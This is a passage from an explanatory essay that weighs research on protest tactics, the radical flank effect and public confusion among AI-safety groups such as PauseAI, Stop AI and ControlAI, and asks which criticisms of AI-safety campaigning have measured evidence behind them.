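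A real campaign produced a similar result. Social Change Lab surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. The study had no control group, and it measured support for an organisation rather than for any policy.

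Other research is less favourable. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which extreme protest tactics reduced support for the movement that used them, because observers identified less with the protesters. The two sets of findings are compatible, since radicals can lose support while a moderate group gains by contrast. But the moderates gain only if the public can tell the groups apart. Few people know the difference between PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI, so a violent attack could easily discredit all three. Studies of whole campaigns, including work by Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock on nonviolent movements from 1900 to 2006, find no general benefit from an armed wing, which can drive away ordinary participants.

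### Which charges have measured support?

Counter-mobilisation has the most evidence because the industry's spending is on public record, but researchers have not measured how much of that spending campaigners caused or how many bills it deterred. The study of state legislators shows that some ways of presenting AI divide the parties, but it does not show that safety campaigns have done so. The best experiments contradict the claim of crowding out among the public, but nobody has properly tested it among officials.

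The claim that warnings started the AI race rests on the founders' own accounts. The claim that alarm discredits the movement or makes people violent rests so far on a few incidents and on research about other movements and tornadoes.
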